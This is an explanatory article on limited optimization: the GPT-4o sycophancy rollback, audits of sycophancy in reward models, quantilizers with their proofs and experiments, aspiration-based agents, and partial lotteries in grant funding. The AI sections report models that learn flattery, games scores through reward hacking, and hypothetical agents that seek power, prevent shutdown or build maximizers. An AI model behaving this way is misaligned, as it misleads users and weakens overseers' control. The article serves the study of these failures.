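The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably added to the problem, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

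A small change in weights can reverse which answer scores higher. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.6. If the ratings count for 30% of the total, the honest answer scores 0.54 and the flattering one 0.53. At 40%, the honest answer scores 0.52 and the flattering one 0.54. If both answers start out equally common and β is 0.01, the optimal policy goes from giving the honest answer 73% of the time to giving the flattering one 88% of the time. OpenAI has not published its real weights, so this example illustrates the mechanism, not the size of the actual shift.

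OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. An A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, also looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release checks tested specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because users had liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

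*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes how the company chose this version. Engineers made many candidate versions and put the few that scored highest for intelligence and safety into the A/B test. One version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and more of them came back each day. This process resembles best-of-n sampling, except that it selects among whole models instead of answers and uses users' approval as the proxy.

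The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. Users complained at once, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that earlier version, from late March, was sycophantic too. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have undone gains in mathematics, science and coding.

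The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. HH was live for only a few days, so the cases can't all be due to that update.

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release checks. It committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or personality, even when the evidence is a tester's judgment and the A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers test models early. In early tests on real traffic, OpenAI later found that sycophantic responses were less common with GPT-5's main model than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paid users.

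### Why ordinary tests missed both

A goblin in a metaphor doesn't make an answer wrong, so no benchmark score fell. Flattery was harder to catch because it improved a result that OpenAI was watching. The A/B test and the new reward both measured users' approval, so the flattery that the reward overvalued was likely to do well in the test too.

Experiments by other researchers support this explanation. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study with 2,405 participants in which validating advice left people more convinced they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. They still preferred the validating assistants and trusted them more.

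The two incentives therefore need different fixes. Nobody had asked for goblins, so OpenAI could remove that preference and keep the playful tone. Users did reward flattery, but their ratings also contain useful information, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A developer who wants to keep that information has to decide how much weight to give approval.

Restoring an old model is a quick fix only while the problem is confined to the new one. OpenAI stopped the flattering update within days because it still had the previous model. But ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins for months after the word was first counted, and by the time OpenAI found the cause, goblins were in the next model's training data.

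### Auditing a reward before training

Developers can look for a bias in the reward before it changes the model. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

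They then used best-of-n sampling to check whether this gap predicted behavior. As n grew, the selected answers agreed with the user's mistake more often on prompts where the reward favored agreement and less often on the others. The prediction held even though the researchers had measured the gaps on responses from a different language model.

How much behavior changes also depends on where it starts. Suppose every endorsement scores 0.1 higher than every correction, and β is 0.1. At the optimum, a model that endorsed the mistake half the time before training does so 73% of the time, but a model that started at 1% reaches only 2.7%. Average scores can mislead when training optimizes strongly, because a few endorsements with extremely high scores can outweigh a lower average. An audit should therefore compare the highest scores as well as the averages.

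Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. They prove that the right penalty keeps such endorsements from becoming more common than in the base model while changing the result of training as little as possible. In the example above, that penalty is 0.1. They did not test the penalty in training. It also requires a reliable detector of agreement, and the model might learn to agree in ways the detector misses. They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question rates the answers, as ChatGPT's users do.

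Small score gaps take a lot of data to detect. Suppose an auditor compares pairs of answers to the same question, where only one answer contains a suspect word, and other differences between the answers make the score gap vary with a standard deviation of 1. The auditor needs about 400 pairs for an average gap of 0.1 to be twice its standard error, and 40,000 pairs for a gap of 0.01. Changing only the suspect word and rescoring the same answer removes most of the unrelated variation. If that reduces the standard deviation to 0.1, 400 pairs are enough to detect a gap of 0.01.

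All of this assumes that the auditor knows what to look for. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automated search that found known biases in a set of human preference data without hints, such as a preference for headings in answers to factual questions. The search examined the data rather than a trained reward model, so its findings only suggest what a model might learn. *RewardExplainer* (2026) started from 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model and identified six likely biases, including favoring needless elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Retraining with data based on these findings made three reward models more resistant to such cues and largely preserved their general ability.

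A small sample can still miss a rare tic. If one answer in a thousand mentions a goblin, 50 pairs have less than a 10% chance of including one. Counting the word is easy once someone has noticed it. Sycophancy is harder to measure because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a tester has to compare what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted. They cite an automated audit by the AI company Anthropic that ran about 4,000 investigations per model and scored sycophancy from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.77 and its successor, Opus 5.5, averaged 1.60. Few comparable measurements exist across companies' newest models.

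### Would more random answers have helped?

Random sampling draws from probabilities that training has already changed, and more randomness would make a rare tic more frequent. Suppose that at some point in a sentence, a trained model gives "goblin" a 1% chance and an ordinary word the other 99%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would increase the chance of "goblin" to about 9%, whereas argmax would never choose it there.

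With flattery, the unwanted answer may be the most probable one. In the earlier example, the trained model flatters 88% of the time, and argmax would raise that to 100%. If the model could choose between the two whole answers at a temperature of 2, the share would fall to 73%, so someone with a bad business plan would still get the honest answer only about a quarter of the time. Returning to the original 50% would require an infinite temperature, at which a real language model, choosing word by word, would write gibberish.

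## Quantilizers: choosing at random from the best few percent

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers in a 2016 workshop paper to let a powerful AI system pursue a score without going to extremes. A quantilizer ranks ordinary actions by score and picks one at random from the top few percent. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work in advance, gives the example of a program that has to make money on the stock market. A program that maximized profit would crash the market if that were the most profitable plan, because its score leaves out the damage to everyone else.

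A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the probability that a human trader would choose each possible plan. It ranks the plans by score and keeps them from the top down until their base probabilities add up to a fraction q. Then it draws one of these plans at random, in proportion to its base probability. With q = 1, it imitates the traders. As q approaches zero, it becomes argmax over every plan that a trader might conceivably choose.

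Suppose traders buy bonds 40% of the time, an index fund 50% and shares in a single company 9%, and spread false rumors to move a share price 1% of the time. Suppose also that expected profit rises in that order. A 10% quantilizer keeps only the last two plans, so it buys the single company's shares 90% of the time and spreads rumors 10%, while argmax always spreads rumors.

### Why hidden harm grows by at most 1/q

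Write γ(a) for the base probability of action a and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Above the cutoff, Q(a) is γ(a)/q, and below it Q(a) is zero. An action that straddles the cutoff gets whatever probability is left, which is never more than γ(a)/q. Now let c(a) be any harm that the score leaves out, with c(a) ≥ 0. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c].$$

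The expected hidden harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. To use this bound, a developer needs to know only how much of the harm ordinary behavior causes on average, not what the harm is.

If one ordinary plan in a million ends in disaster and q is 1%, the quantilizer's chance of disaster is at most one in 10,000. It reaches that limit only if every disastrous plan scores in the top 1%. If disasters are equally common at every score, the chance stays at one in a million. Argmax has no such limit, because it causes a disaster every time if the highest-scoring plan is disastrous. But even a one in 10,000 risk adds up over many decisions. After 10,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%.

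The best q depends on how bad a disaster would be. Suppose a plan's score is its percentile, from 0 to 1, and a disaster does 1,000 points of damage on the same scale. The base distribution then loses an average of 0.001 per decision to disasters, which the score doesn't count. The quantilizer's average score is 1 − q/2 and its average loss is at most 0.001/q, so its average worth is at least 1 − q/2 − 0.001/q.

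| q | Average score | Guaranteed average worth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 4.5% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 1% | 0.995 | 0.895 |
| 0.1% | 0.9995 | about 0 |

The guarantee is highest when choosing from about the top 4.5%. Narrowing the choice from there to the top 0.1% adds about 0.02 to the score but puts almost all the guaranteed worth at risk.

Taylor also proved that a q-quantilizer gets the highest average score of any rule that keeps expected harm to at most 1/q times the base level, whatever the harm turns out to be. All the harm might come from a single action, so such a rule can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. To maximize the average score under that cap, the rule must give the highest-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities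 add up to 1, which is what a q-quantilizer does. A developer who knows something about which plans are harmful can do better, for instance by removing those plans first.

### The cap matters more than the randomness

Best-of-n sampling also never makes an answer more than n times as likely as before. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same limit but reaches a higher average score. It draws evenly from the top 1/n of answers, so its average percentile is 1 − 1/(2n), compared with 1 − 1/(n + 1) for best-of-n.

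| Cap on how much likelier an answer can become | Quantilizer's average percentile | Best-of-n's average percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 87.5 | 80.0 |
| 16 times | 96.9 | 94.1 |
| 100 times | 99.5 | 99.0 |

A 25% quantilizer would also do better than best-of-4 in the earlier example of a reward model whose top 5% of answers are worthless. Its average quality would be 0.68, compared with 0.62 for best-of-4.

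A rule with a lower KL divergence can still allow a larger increase in the probability of a rare disaster. Best-of-199 has the same average percentile as a 1% quantilizer and a lower KL divergence (4.30 versus 4.61), but it can make a rare disaster up to 199 times as likely, compared with 100 times for the quantilizer. A developer who worries about rare disasters should therefore compare the caps on this increase.

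Choosing at random gives little protection without a cap on how much a plan's probability can increase. Suppose all plans have the same score except a one-in-a-million plan, which is mistakenly scored 20 points higher. A softmax at a temperature of 1, weighted by base probabilities, picks that plan 99.8% of the time, while a 1% quantilizer picks it at most 0.01% of the time. A KL penalty can also fail to prevent this problem. Raising the plan's probability from one in a million to 1% produces a KL divergence of only 0.08, less than half that of best-of-2 sampling. This helps explain why Kwa and colleagues found that a KL penalty can fail when a score's errors have heavy tails.

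Some randomness is still necessary. A rule that always takes the same plan gives it a probability of 100%, which respects the cap only if the base distribution gives that plan a probability of at least q. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that systems that maximize a weighted sum of score and resemblance to human behavior have the same problem. Such a system can still settle on one very rare action, with no limit on the possible loss.

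### Building one from samples

The reference page *Quantilization* on the discussion site LessWrong describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But the selection step is easy to build for a language model. The system draws 1,000 answers, ranks them with a reward model and picks one of the top ten at random. Sriraman and Block proposed this rule as an alternative to best-of-n.

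The cap holds exactly, even though the system sees only a sample. It picks at random from the top ten of 1,000 draws, so each draw has at most a one-in-ten chance of being the final choice, and no answer becomes more than 100 times as likely as before. Best-of-100, which takes the top one of 100 draws, has the same cap and is the version of the rule that needs the fewest draws. Drawing 1,000 answers instead raises the average percentile of the chosen answer from 99.0 to 99.45, a small gain for the extra computing.

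The larger benefit is that the cap doesn't depend on the number of draws. Going from 100 draws to 10,000 raises the cap from 100 to 10,000 with best-of-n but leaves it at 100 with the top-1% rule, which is why Sriraman and Block's guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows. Users can undo this protection by rerunning the system. Generating five answers this way and keeping the favorite raises the cap to 500.

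### Many small choices can undo the cap

If a quantilizer chooses each step of a plan separately, each step can become 1/q times as likely, so a particular sequence of T steps can become $(1/q)^T$ times as likely.

A program that presses six random digits on a keypad has a one in a million chance of entering the code that switches off a fire alarm. With random pressing as the base distribution, a 10% quantilizer that chooses one digit at a time always presses the digit with the highest score, so it enters the code every time if the score happens to favor those digits. A 10% quantilizer that draws all six digits at once enters the code at most once in 100,000 tries. For the same reason, a language model should quantilize whole answers rather than individual words. Even with q = 50% for each word, a 100-word answer could become up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as likely as under the base distribution.

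Quantilizing whole plans instead of individual steps gives up most of the benefit when plans have many steps. Suppose a plan has 100 independent steps, each step's score is its percentile, and the plan's score is the sum of its step scores. A 1% quantilizer that chooses each step separately averages the 99.5th percentile per step. One that chooses whole plans averages about the 58th percentile per step, because even the top 1% of random plans consist mostly of ordinary steps.

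Separate choices are safe if the harm from each step adds up. Each step then causes at most 1/q times its usual harm, so the total is at most 1/q times the usual total. The assumption that harm adds up is reasonable for a robot that might break a plate each time it carries one, but it fails for the keypad, where no single digit does any harm.

Vanessa Kosoy's "quantilal" policies are a compromise. She assumes that hidden harm depends on the situations an agent gets into and adds up over time. The cap then applies to how often the agent visits each situation, rather than to every possible history, and a computer can find the best policy in a reasonable time. To protect the fire alarm, the description of a situation would have to include the digits already pressed.

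### Where a safe base distribution would come from

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares a quantilizer to someone who picks at random from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. The pick is probably safe even if nobody can vouch for any particular apple. It also raises the questions of where a trustworthy heap would come from and how to estimate its error.

The usual suggestion is to have a quantilizer choose from plans that people would make. In practice, a developer would use a model that imitates people, so the guarantee would depend on how often the model's plans cause disasters. If people cause a disaster once in a million plans but the model does so once in 10,000, a 1% quantilizer's limit rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100. Checking the model's rate is also hard. To be 95% confident that it is no higher than one in a million, a developer would have to try about 3 million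 plans without a disaster.

Records of past behavior can provide that much evidence for common tasks, such as ordering supplies, and simulations can help with others. Neither helps much with a task nobody has done before. Even a good record may not apply to an AI system. A sale of 1,000 shares is harmless when one trader makes it, but could cause a crash if a million copies of a program made it in the same minute.

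A very accurate imitation of one person can also put almost all the base probability on a single action, and selecting by score then changes little unless q is extremely small. Imitating a large group of people instead would restore some variety.

The proof also assumes that the score leaves out harms but no benefits. Suppose half of ordinary actions have hidden benefits of 100 and half have hidden harms of 100. Imitating people would lose nothing on average, but if the harmful half scores higher, a 50% quantilizer loses 100 on average. Taylor acknowledged that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

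Carey works out which rule has the best guarantee in each case. If hidden benefits have an upper limit, a quantilizer has the best guarantee, though it gets weaker as that limit rises. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If harm is limited but benefits aren't, either argmax or imitation beats every quantilizer in between. Argmax can do well there because no choice can lose more than the limit.

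### When good plans are as rare as bad ones

Suppose only one human plan in a billion would cure a disease. To have a good chance of picking it, a quantilizer needs a q close to one in a billion. It can then pick a plan up to a billion times as often as a human would, so even if only one human plan in a million is disastrous, every plan it picks could be disastrous. A quantilizer is useful only if good plans are much more common than disastrous plans with equally high scores.

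*An Unethical Optimization Principle* (Beale, Battey and colleagues, 2019) shows that under mild conditions, an AI that maximizes risk-adjusted return is disproportionately likely to pick an unethical strategy, even if few available strategies are unethical. A quantilizer limits this effect only if q is much larger than the share of unethical strategies. If that share is 0.1%, a 1% quantilizer picks an unethical strategy at most 10% of the time, but a 0.1% quantilizer could pick one every time. In the stock market example, lowering q from 10% to 1% leaves spreading rumors as the only option.

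*Embedded Agency* warns that lowering q may seem to improve results until the system suddenly fails. A developer watching only the score would see it rise the whole way. Improving the base distribution is safer than lowering q. If the plans come from a team of specialists who would find the cure once in 1,000 plans, q can be a million times larger. Splitting the search into stages doesn't have the same advantage, because the stages' caps multiply.

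Taylor's title describes quantilizers as a tool for "limited optimization", and a moderate improvement on human work is enough for many tasks. MIRI also mentions a version that limits the system's impact only within a chosen domain, which could allow larger gains outside it.

A quantilizer may also seek power if ordinary plans involve seeking it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilization among the decision rules it analyzes, so the concern extends beyond exact maximizers. MIRI answers that people rarely try to seize control of everything, so such plans are unlikely under a human base distribution. This protects better against extreme plans than against common ones, such as gathering more money than a task needs.

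### Is a quantilizer just a weak maximizer?

Picking one plan out of 1,024 random draws takes 10 bits of choice, because ten yes-or-no answers can identify it. Selecting as strongly as a q-quantilizer takes about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, or 6.6 bits for q = 1% and 20 bits for q = one in a million. Critics conclude that a quantilizer is little more than a maximizer with a very short output, which safety researchers had already considered and found unsatisfactory.

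The number of bits measures how strongly a system selects, but the effect of that selection depends on the available options. Twenty bits are enough to specify any four-letter command, and such a command might start a dangerous program. A system that uses the same 20 bits to choose among a million plans by careful people can only pick one of those plans. The criticism is therefore strongest when the base distribution includes arbitrary computer programs or short instructions for running them, and weaker when it contains only plans that people would make.

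Weak selection can also be useful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that a capable enough agent causes a catastrophe by maximizing a proxy unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. With much less information, an agent can still improve on existing behavior if a constraint keeps it close to that behavior. The paper uses a soft constraint instead of a quantilizer's hard cap, so its result supports limited optimization in general more than quantilizers in particular.

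A system that only has to be good enough might also build a maximizer, since a maximizer would easily meet the target. MIRI argues that a quantilizer is less likely to do this if such delegation would be bizarre under the base distribution. But *Embedded Agency* says a quantilizer that does modify itself or build a new agent has no special reason to keep the quantilizing rule. The protection therefore depends on how often people would build maximizers, and AI developers routinely train systems to maximize rewards.

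### Tests in small worlds

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One, two or four "goal" tiles gave a true reward of 0.9 per step. One misleading tile appeared to give 1 but gave nothing, and the empty tiles gave 0.1. The quantilizing agent explored the grid, picked at random from the tiles whose apparent reward was above a threshold, and stayed on that tile. The researchers compared it with Q-learning, a standard method that learns which actions lead to the most reward, and with a softmax version of Q-learning. The table shows the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. Its last row shows what an agent would get by picking with equal chance among the goal tiles and the misleading tile.

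| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Even draw | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

With two or four goal tiles, the quantilizer did about as well as expected from an even draw. With one goal tile and a strict threshold, it did much worse, so it evidently did not choose evenly between the two tiles in those runs. Individual runs also differed widely from the averages. An agent that draws evenly from four good tiles and one worthless tile lands on the worthless one a fifth of the time.

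Everitt and colleagues explain that choosing at random helps because errors tend to be where the score is highest. Choosing this way would not help if the errors were scattered randomly. They prove that if at most 0.1% of states have a false reward and enough states have a high reward, their agent loses at most 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, while an ordinary reward maximizer can lose almost everything.

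The set of options the agent draws from also matters. If many routes lead to one misleading tile, a random draw from the best routes will usually end at that tile. Everitt and colleagues therefore have the agent draw from the places where the reward comes from, instead of from routes. A developer who quantilizes written plans has a similar problem if the base distribution contains hundreds of slightly different versions of one harmful trick. A score threshold alone also sets no fixed limit on how much more often the agent picks a plan than the base distribution would. If only one plan in a million passes the threshold, the agent picks that plan every time.

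Carey tested quantilizers that learned from human demonstrations in three simple simulated tasks:

| Task | What the score rewarded | What the designer wanted | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Moving to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | 901 |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Leaning forward | Staying up and moving forward | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Points without trapping the ball between bumpers | 380 |

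Each quantilizer imitated only the demonstrations with the highest scores. In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better by the designer's standard than systems trained to maximize the score, which learned to exploit it. The Hopper maximizer, for example, leaned forward and fell over.

However, only the 1% quantilizer in Hopper was clearly better than plain imitation of all the demonstrations, and in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore too broad. Results were weak in Pinball, the only task to which Taylor's guarantee applied. One likely reason is that the top 1% of 380 demonstrations is about four games, too few for a network to learn from.

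Direct tests of quantilizers remain rare, and these two used small simulated tasks. Researchers have since tested related rules on larger systems. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft best-of-n on models that control robots, choosing among 75 candidate actions. The better settings raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 8 to 9 percentage points from 43.8%, but very soft selection lost most of that gain.

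### Aiming for a target instead of the top

Quantilizers still prefer higher scores, whereas Jobst Heitzig's series of posts *Aspiration-based designs* explores agents that don't maximize at all. The user sets a range, such as 95 to 105 paperclips, and the agent looks for behavior whose expected result falls within it. If one action would produce 80 paperclips on average and another 120, the agent can choose between them with equal probability, for an expected result of 100.

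An agent asked for "at least 100 paperclips" could still maximize its probability of reaching 100, for instance by building spare factories or preventing anyone from switching it off. Heitzig therefore also avoids maximizing the probability of success and lets the user ask for a probability well below 100%.

A target of 100 paperclips on average can be a poor description of what the user wants, because a 1% chance of 10,000 paperclips and a 99% chance of none also meets it. Many ways of making exactly 100 paperclips could be harmful too, and the target doesn't exclude them, so the designer needs further rules for choosing among them. Critics of the approach argue that the main danger is a capable agent with the wrong goal, whether or not it maximizes.

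A base distribution could provide one of those further rules. If 5% of human plans would produce between 95 and 105 paperclips, an agent could draw one of those plans at random, in proportion to its base probability. No plan would become more than 20 times as likely as it was under the base distribution, the same cap as for a 5% quantilizer. Unlike a quantilizer, the agent would also reject a plan expected to produce a million paperclips.

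## Research grants: lotteries among near-equal candidates

Like a quantilizer, some research funders draw at random among high-scoring options, but they do so because they doubt that the scores can distinguish between the best applications.

Most funders have several experts score each application, rank the applications by those scores, and award grants from the top down until the money runs out. The funding line is the point in the ranking where the money runs out, and it is the cutoff of a top-k rule. Formas, a Swedish government research council, received 1,024 applications to its 2025 open call, Explore. According to Formas' *Explore* (2025), almost 300 of them had an average score of 6 or 7, but only 85 got a grant.

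### What scores show near the line

Reviewers often disagree about the same application. The intraclass correlation measures how much they agree. It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than between reviewers. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites values of 0.18 to 0.37 for nine programs at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 for the Austrian Science Fund. Because of the winner's curse, a value of 0.37 means that a top application would keep only about 37% of its lead over the average one if new reviewers scored it.

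Other studies found higher agreement among reviewers. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* notes that several low figures come from studies of a narrow range of applications, such as the top 18%, and that agreement was higher across the full range. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement in a European Union program, perhaps partly because most of the proposals were good. The findings are compatible if reviewers can tell a good application from a poor one more easily than they can rank two good ones, as they must near the funding line in a competitive call.

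Reviewers can also agree and be wrong. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a study of 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), in which grants with better scores had more citations and patents. A reanalysis found that this held only for the top 2% of scores. Among grants in the top 20%, the better-scored of two grants was the more successful one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The NIH and similar agencies usually set their funding cutoff between the top 10% and the top 20%. Even the result for the top 2% may partly reflect fame, which can bring a researcher both better scores and more citations.

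### How funders run the draw

In *Research Funding*, Fang and Casadevall (2016) proposed using peer review to identify the best proposals and a lottery to choose among them. In the most common version of this partial lottery, the funder awards grants to the top group, rejects the bottom group and draws lots among the rest.

Formas used this design for Explore in 2025, with these results:

| Group | Applications | Grants | Chance of a grant |
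|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Competitive and of similar quality | 220 | 65 | 30% |
| Not competitive enough | 784 | 0 | 0% |

Experts still graded every application. Formas' *Explore puts chance to work* (2025) explains that the draw replaced only the panel meeting, where a minor detail or a persuasive reviewer could affect the outcome. Formas formed the groups by adjusting the grades for differences in how reviewers use the scale and combining them with an overall rating of how competitive each application was. Its *Frequently asked questions about Explore 2025* (2025) adds that a computer program makes the draw and that anyone can request the records and repeat it.

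Formas's groups resemble the pattern in the NIH data, with about 2% of applications funded directly and the next 21% in the draw. But the lottery only splits the sharp drop in the chance of funding into two smaller drops. Under the usual rule, the 85th application is certain to get a grant and the 86th has no chance, a drop of 100 percentage points. Applications in the lottery have a 30% chance, so the drop is 70 points at the upper edge of the draw and 30 at the lower edge. Wherever a funder puts the two edges, the drops add up to 100 points. Reviewers' biases can also still affect who gets into the draw.

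The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, has used a simpler design for its Small Research Grants since 2022. Its Fellows check whether each application meets a quality threshold, and the Academy chooses at random among the roughly 60% that do. New Zealand's Health Research Council, which in 2013 became the first funder to adopt a partial lottery, also chooses at random among all applications above a threshold, according to Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*. With this design, score differences above the threshold don't affect an application's chances, so even the best application can lose to one that barely passed.

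The Swiss National Science Foundation uses a statistical model to identify applications that are too close in quality to rank reliably. The model adjusts for strict and lenient reviewers and estimates each application's quality, with an interval around the estimate. If there is money for 100 grants, the 100th highest estimate becomes the provisional funding line. Applications whose whole interval lies above the line get a grant, those whose whole interval lies below it get none, and the rest enter a lottery with equal chances. When Goldberg and colleagues applied the method to 353 Swiss applications from 2020, 28% qualified for funding outright and only about 13 applications entered the lottery, each with a 54% chance of a grant.

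### Starting from ranges of plausible quality

Goldberg and colleagues prove that a lottery can't improve a funder's expected result if the funder's model gives correct probabilities for every application's quality, just as it can't improve on choosing the highest-scoring applications when the scores are accurate. A funder with such a model needs some other reason to randomize.

Their reason is that funders seldom have probabilities they can trust. They propose MERIT, a method that uses only a range of plausible quality for each application. The following example has four proposals, two reviewers and money for two grants. The three-group lottery funds proposals with an average score of 7 or more and rejects those below 5.

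| Proposal | Reviewers' scores | Average | Funding line | Three-group lottery | MERIT | Clipped Linear Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 and 9 | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| B | 5 and 8 | 6.5 | 100% | 50% | 33% | 60% |
| C | 4 and 6 | 5 | 0% | 50% | 33% | 30% |
| D | 3 and 6 | 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 33% | 20% |

MERIT first compares the proposals' ranges, which here run from each proposal's lower score to its higher one. A's lower score is above the higher scores of C and D, so MERIT treats A as better than both. Every other pair of ranges overlaps, so it treats the order within those pairs as unknown. Only B could be better than A, so A must be one of the two best proposals. The other could be B, C or D.

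MERIT then picks the probabilities that give the best result in the worst case. If the funder chose A and B, it would get both of the best proposals if B is second best, but only one if C or D is. Funding A and giving B, C and D a one-third chance each gets the funder 1.33 of the two best proposals on average, whichever of the three is second best. A final adjustment ensures that MERIT never funds a proposal while rejecting one that is clearly better.

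Thousands of applications can be ordered in far too many ways to list, but Goldberg and colleagues' algorithm took less than five minutes for more than 11,000 conference papers. In simulations based on the Swiss model, MERIT did about as well on average as the Swiss lottery, and in the worst case it selected a share of the best candidates that was up to 19 percentage points higher.

This caution leaves out useful information. A candidate's chance under MERIT depends only on whether ranges overlap, so B gets the same chance as D even though B's average is two points higher. Goldberg and colleagues accept that a funder with a reliable model might do better to choose by the model's estimates.

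Adding a grant can also lower an applicant's chances. If the funder in the example had only one grant, MERIT would choose between A and B with equal probability. With a second grant, B's chance falls from 50% to 33%, because C and D could now be among the best two. The Swiss method has the same problem. In the 2020 data, raising the number of grants from 89 to 90 cut some applications' chances from 75% to 52%.

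### A lottery without a cliff

Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, start from a different goal, which is that a small change in one review should make only a small difference to anyone's chances. Their Clipped Linear Lottery gives proposal i, with average score $u_i$, the probability

$$p_i=\min\{1,\ \max\{0,\ w\,u_i+b\}\}.$$

The funder chooses the slope w, which sets how much each extra point raises a proposal's probability of funding, and then sets b so that the probabilities add up to the number of grants. In the example, w is 0.2, so each point adds 20 percentage points, and b is −0.7. That gives A a probability of 0.2 × 8 − 0.7 = 0.9. A standard sampling method then draws exactly two proposals with these probabilities.

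The next table shows what happens if one reviewer changes one score by one point.

| Change | Three-group lottery | MERIT | Clipped Linear Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| D's score of 3 becomes 4 | D goes from 0% to 33% | D stays at 33% | D goes from 20% to 27.5% |
| A's score of 7 becomes 6 | A stays at 100% | A goes from 100% to 50% | A goes from 90% to 82.5% |

In the three-group lottery, the extra point lifts D into the draw, which also cuts B's and C's chances from 50% to 33%. Under MERIT, chances change abruptly at a different point, when A's range touches those of C and D. No proposal is then clearly better than any other, so all four get an equal chance. Under the Clipped Linear Lottery, no one-point change in the example moves any proposal's chance by more than 10 percentage points.

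Goldberg and colleagues simulated a lottery for speaking slots using real reviews from two machine-learning conferences. Under MERIT or the Swiss method, changing one reviewer's score by a single point could shift a paper's chance of a slot by more than 30 percentage points. They searched for the change with the largest effect, so a typical change would matter less.

A gentler slope makes the lottery smoother but funds weaker proposals. In the example, the average score of the funded proposals falls from 7.25 with a funding line to 6.75. With n applications and k grants, the loss per grant is never more than

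$$\frac{1-k/n}{4w},$$

which is 0.625 points here. When the funder goes by average scores and accepts 10% of applications, no equally smooth rule can reduce the guaranteed maximum loss by more than a tenth, unless the slope is very gentle. Softmax sampling can be as smooth, but in Goldberg and colleagues' tests it always lost more quality, because it gives even the weakest application some chance.

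Smoothness can conflict with funding the clearly better proposal. In the example, A loses 10% of the time, and C or D then gets a grant. With a slope of 0.25 or more, A would always get a grant. A funder can often find a slope that avoids such results, but no rule can guarantee both smoothness and funding the clearly better proposal for every set of scores. If all the ranges are narrow and separate, respecting their order requires a funding line. Goldberg and colleagues have not yet tested how reviewers or applicants respond to a smooth lottery.

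### What happened after funders switched

Applications to the British Academy's scheme rose from around 600 to more than 1,100 in the latest round, according to its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). Assessors no longer have to rank the applications that pass, but they have many more to read. The Academy set out to reduce the burden on assessors, and one of the scheme's funders says it has, but the announcement gives no figures for the hours they spend.

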